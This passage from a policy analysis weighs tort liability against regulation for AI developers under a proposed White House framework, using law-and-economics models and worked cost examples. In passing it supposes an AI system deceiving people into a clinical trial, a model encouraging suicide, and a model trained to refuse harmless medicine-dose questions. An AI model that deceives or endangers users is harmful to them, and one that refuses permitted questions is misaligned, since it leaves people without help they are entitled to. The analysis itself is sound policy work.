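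Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the danger better than officials do. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but officials may know more about some threats, such as how a terrorist group would go about making a biological weapon. Developers also don't fully understand the worst risks of their own models, and liability can discourage them from finding out, because an internal report on a dangerous flaw may become the plaintiff's best evidence. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this effect "quite disturbing", because society relies on these companies to discover the risks. A regulator can require developers to investigate those risks despite the legal exposure.

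**Ability to pay.** A company can't lose more than it owns, so damages beyond that amount give it no further reason to take care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that it affects firms as well as individuals, since both often cause harm well beyond their assets. The largest developers could pay for almost any individual injury, but not for a pandemic. Regulation works regardless of a company's assets, so this test strongly favors it for catastrophic risks.

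Liability also deters less when victims can't identify who harmed them, or when each loses too little to sue. A family with a teenager's chat history knows which company to sue, but someone who lost money to a cloned voice may never learn which tool the scammer used. Outsiders may not hear about an accident inside a laboratory. A liability shield weakens deterrence in the same way, because a developer has no more reason to fear a claim that the law blocks than one that nobody brings.

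**Administrative costs.** A regulator has to pay its staff every year, while courts become involved only after something goes wrong. But Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, litigants' time and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. With thousands of small app makers, it is probably still cheaper to sue the few that cause harm than to supervise them all. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so supervising them should cost little compared with the damage they could do.

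Together, these tests favor liability for most ordinary injuries and regulation for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Shavell observed a similar division in other industries, where governments leave typical accidents mainly to the courts but directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

Shavell also found that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets a single standard, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. If companies are also liable for harm, the more dangerous ones have a reason to exceed the standard, and the regulator can set it lower than it would with regulation alone.

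In Shavell's model, regulation is unnecessary only when victims always sue and companies can always pay in full. The White House could use this result to argue for light regulation, but only if it kept liability strong. If liability is weak enough, preventing harm depends entirely on regulation.

### A $2 million precaution

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 million in harm. A $2 million monitoring system would cut that chance to 1 percent. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, would fall from $5 million to $1 million. The system is worth buying because it prevents $4 million in expected harm, twice what it costs.

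A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the $2 million monitoring. But if 70 percent of the harm would come from users' crimes, and Congress had adopted the broad reading of the third-party clause, the developer would be liable for only the other 30 percent. Monitoring would then save it $1.2 million in expected damages, which is less than monitoring costs, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

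The same thing happens if the developer is fully liable but has only $40 million. Its expected payment falls from $2 million to $400,000, a saving of $1.6 million, which is still less than the cost.

This developer will buy the monitoring only if it expects to pay at least $50 million when the harm occurs. Two weaknesses that would not change its decision separately can therefore change it together. If the developer had ample money and a 70 percent chance of losing a lawsuit, it would expect to pay $70 million and would buy the monitoring. It would also buy the monitoring if it were certain to lose but had only $60 million. If it had both a 70 percent chance of losing and only $60 million, it would expect to pay $42 million and would not buy the monitoring.

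Courts could make up for lawsuits that never happen by awarding damages greater than the harm. If victims of a $100 million harm succeeded only 30 percent of the time, damages of about $333 million would restore the developer's full incentive to prevent it. But larger awards wouldn't increase the incentive for a developer that has only $40 million, and they can't help if the law bars the claim.

A rule requiring the monitoring would get the developer to do it in all these cases, as long as the penalty for ignoring the rule was large enough. Congress could therefore rely on the rule and limit liability, or rely on liability alone. If it rejected the rule and also limited liability, the developer would save $2 million by skipping the monitoring, and the public would bear $4 million in avoidable expected harm.

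### When liability does too much

Liability can also keep a useful model off the market. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from a model that gives health advice, and users get another $30 million a year in benefits they don't pay for. Even with every worthwhile precaution, the model sometimes suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, causing $15 million a year in harm. Society is $25 million a year better off with the model, but the developer would lose $5 million a year if it were liable for all the harm.

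If the developer were strictly liable for all of that harm, it would lose $5 million a year and withdraw the model. Under negligence, it would owe nothing as long as it took reasonable care, so it would keep selling the model.

A negligence rule can lead to the opposite mistake. If the unpaid benefits were only $2 million, the model would do $3 million more harm than good, but a careful developer would still earn its $10 million and stay in business. More generally, Shavell argues that negligence makes companies careful but doesn't make them consider whether to do the activity at all, or how much of it to do.

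Ramakrishnan opposes general strict liability because he believes general-purpose models produce large benefits that their developers can't charge for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. It seems wrong to make the developer pay for the theft merely because the model taught well. Strict liability could also make models less useful without driving them off the market. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it might train its model to refuse questions about doses, even though most people who ask want to avoid an overdose.

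These are probably the best arguments for limiting developers' liability, but they don't justify the broad reading of the White House's clause. Ramakrishnan calls it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible" to say that developers should never be liable for misuse. He prefers a negligence standard because it lets judges dismiss weak claims against careful developers while still hearing strong ones against careless developers. When a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would even let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction.

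### Harm that deployers and users can prevent

Developers aren't always in the best position to prevent harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. An agency can catch this by testing the chatbot against its own terms and past customer questions, which the developer doesn't have. It would make little sense to have the developer pay for a mistake the agency could have caught quickly, especially since the agency would then have less reason to check.

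The same applies when a customer changes the model. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university made the mistake, and the developer had no reason to expect it. Users have responsibilities too, and a lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations could have prevented the harm by spending an hour reading them.

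Developers are better placed to fix a flaw that affects many customers. If 200 businesses each had to spend $50,000 on a filter, they would spend $10 million in total, so a developer that could fix the model once for $1 million should do so.

The White House's clause protects developers based on whether a third party broke the law, not on who could have prevented the harm. A scammer could easily prevent his own scam but doesn't want to, so the law has to influence someone else who can prevent it, such as the developer. On the other hand, the clause wouldn't protect a developer from a claim over the travel agency's mistake unless the agency had also broken the law.

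### Harms too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants much stronger liability for AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to using dynamite, which is subject to strict liability, meaning that users must pay for the damage they cause even if they were careful. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers impose risks on everyone else without bearing the cost, and that strict liability would correct this directly. He adds that it would give developers a reason to invent new safety methods, whereas negligence would require only established ones.

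Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for catastrophic risks after near misses, while they still can. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a clinical trial, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If the jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each victim another $20 million in punitive damages.

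Weil's method is clever but difficult to put into practice. He acknowledges that courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the actual harm. Here the multiple would be 200. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator needs a similar estimate and has to make it before anyone has seen the system fail. He also accepts that his method wouldn't work well if the first serious accident was likely to be the catastrophe itself.

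He would also require insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk couldn't release the model. This would work much like a license, except that the insurers or investors with money at risk would make the decision. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), an announcement of a February talk by Weil, lists the same three measures.

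Weil was responding to a Lawfare article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who give liability a smaller role and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Ramakrishnan has since illustrated why with the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion in harm, and can choose among three safety programs. The table uses his figures to calculate the total cost of each choice to society and to the developer under strict liability, including the cost of the program.

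| Safety program | Cost | Chance of the harm | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but the developer would choose the basic one, because it can't lose more than $5 billion.

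Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a stronger incentive in such cases, since extra precautions might persuade a jury to excuse the developer altogether. On these figures, the developer would buy the advanced program if it counted as reasonable care, because $50 million with no liability is better than $60 million. But if reasonable care required the comprehensive program, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Only a rule backed by penalties or the power to stop a release would make the comprehensive program the better choice. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that frontier AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs.

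Another article in Lawfare says that frontier companies underinvest in safety partly because they can't be made to pay damages that exceed their assets, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. It proposes making the companies share residual liability. This would make more money available for damages and might encourage the companies to monitor one another, but it still wouldn't fully cover a disaster whose damages exceeded their combined assets.

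The third-party clause wouldn't affect Weil's clinical trial example, because the AI system in it acted by itself. On the broad reading, the clause would block the punitive damages he proposes when a criminal causes a near miss. A state that passed the insurance requirement he proposes would also probably face a claim that it was regulating AI development. The White House's advice would therefore make it harder for states to try the main proposal for governing frontier AI through liability.

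### Evidence on safety spending and innovation

There is little direct evidence of how liability changes AI developers' spending on safety. Tsoy's paper uses a mathematical model, not data from real companies. In the model, one developer sells access to several competing businesses, and at first only the businesses pay for accidents. These businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little because its fees can't recover all of the benefit its customers get from its investment.

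Making the developer liable doesn't necessarily fix this, because liability can raise or lower the developer's investment, and the developer can pass the cost on in higher fees. Minimum safety standards do raise investment in Tsoy's model, although strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. An earlier model by other researchers found that weak safety rules could reduce investment, so these results depend heavily on the assumptions. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller failures, such as toxic replies and bad advice.

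Evidence from other industries is mixed. Ramakrishnan cites research in which plaintiffs' investigations helped bring about car recalls. He also quotes a summary of studies that found companies were deterred more by the threat to their reputations than by the money they might have to pay. If that is true of AI companies, the $2 million example understates the effect lawsuits can have, and the public would lose more than the damages if a shield ended cases before plaintiffs saw internal documents.

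Vaccines are the best example of liability holding back useful products. Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production. According to one study he cites, research flourished and new vaccines won approval after Congress protected manufacturers from liability. It is harder to tell whether lawsuits led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards for teenagers, because the company was under pressure from regulators and the press while families were suing it.

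### What Congress has required in return for protection

When Congress protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits in 1986, it set up a compensation program for people with certain injuries and funded it with a tax on vaccines. The FDA continued to review each vaccine before sale.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offered nuclear power companies a similar bargain. It capped their liability and required them to buy insurance up to the cap, while detailed safety regulation also applied. Weil thinks the regulation became so strict that it almost entirely stifled the industry. He also rejects the act as a model for AI, because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

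Guns are a closer precedent for what critics fear. Congress had already kept guns outside the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority when it limited lawsuits against gun makers. Gun makers need a federal license, but no federal agency sets general safety standards for the design of guns made in the United States.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an exchange for AI that is closer to those for vaccines and nuclear power. Developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. This protection resembles the broad reading of the third-party clause, but the White House does not ask developers for certification or anything else in return.

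### Which parts of the charge hold

The charge that the framework shields developers is strongest for frontier development. Existing agencies have little authority over it, the White House opposes a new body that could write rules for it, and states would lose the power to regulate it. Lawsuits would remain, but they are a weak deterrent against harm that no company could pay for. Dropping the third-party clause would make only a limited difference, because a developer that risked causing a trillion dollars in harm would still have too little reason to be careful.

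For scams, stalking and other crimes that people commit with AI, whether the framework shields developers depends mainly on how Congress writes that clause. Developers can usually pay for such harms, so lawsuits could work well. The broad reading would block lawsuits when the criminal is hard to find and the developer could have stopped him cheaply. The narrow reading would allow most of them, so calling the clause a shield would be an exaggeration.

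The charge that the framework shields developers is weak when a developer deceives its customers or its own agent causes the harm, because general laws would still apply. It is also weak for products such as medical devices, where a sector regulator can already demand evidence of safety. EPIC is right that the exceptions for general laws don't protect new state AI laws, but Weissman exaggerated in saying that the White House aimed to override "all state laws and rules dealing with AI".

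Under both clauses, Congress could still give an existing department power over frontier models or create a federal claim against careless developers. But the White House recommended neither step. If Congress passed only what the White House recommended, frontier developers would face few safety rules and, on the broad reading, fewer lawsuits.
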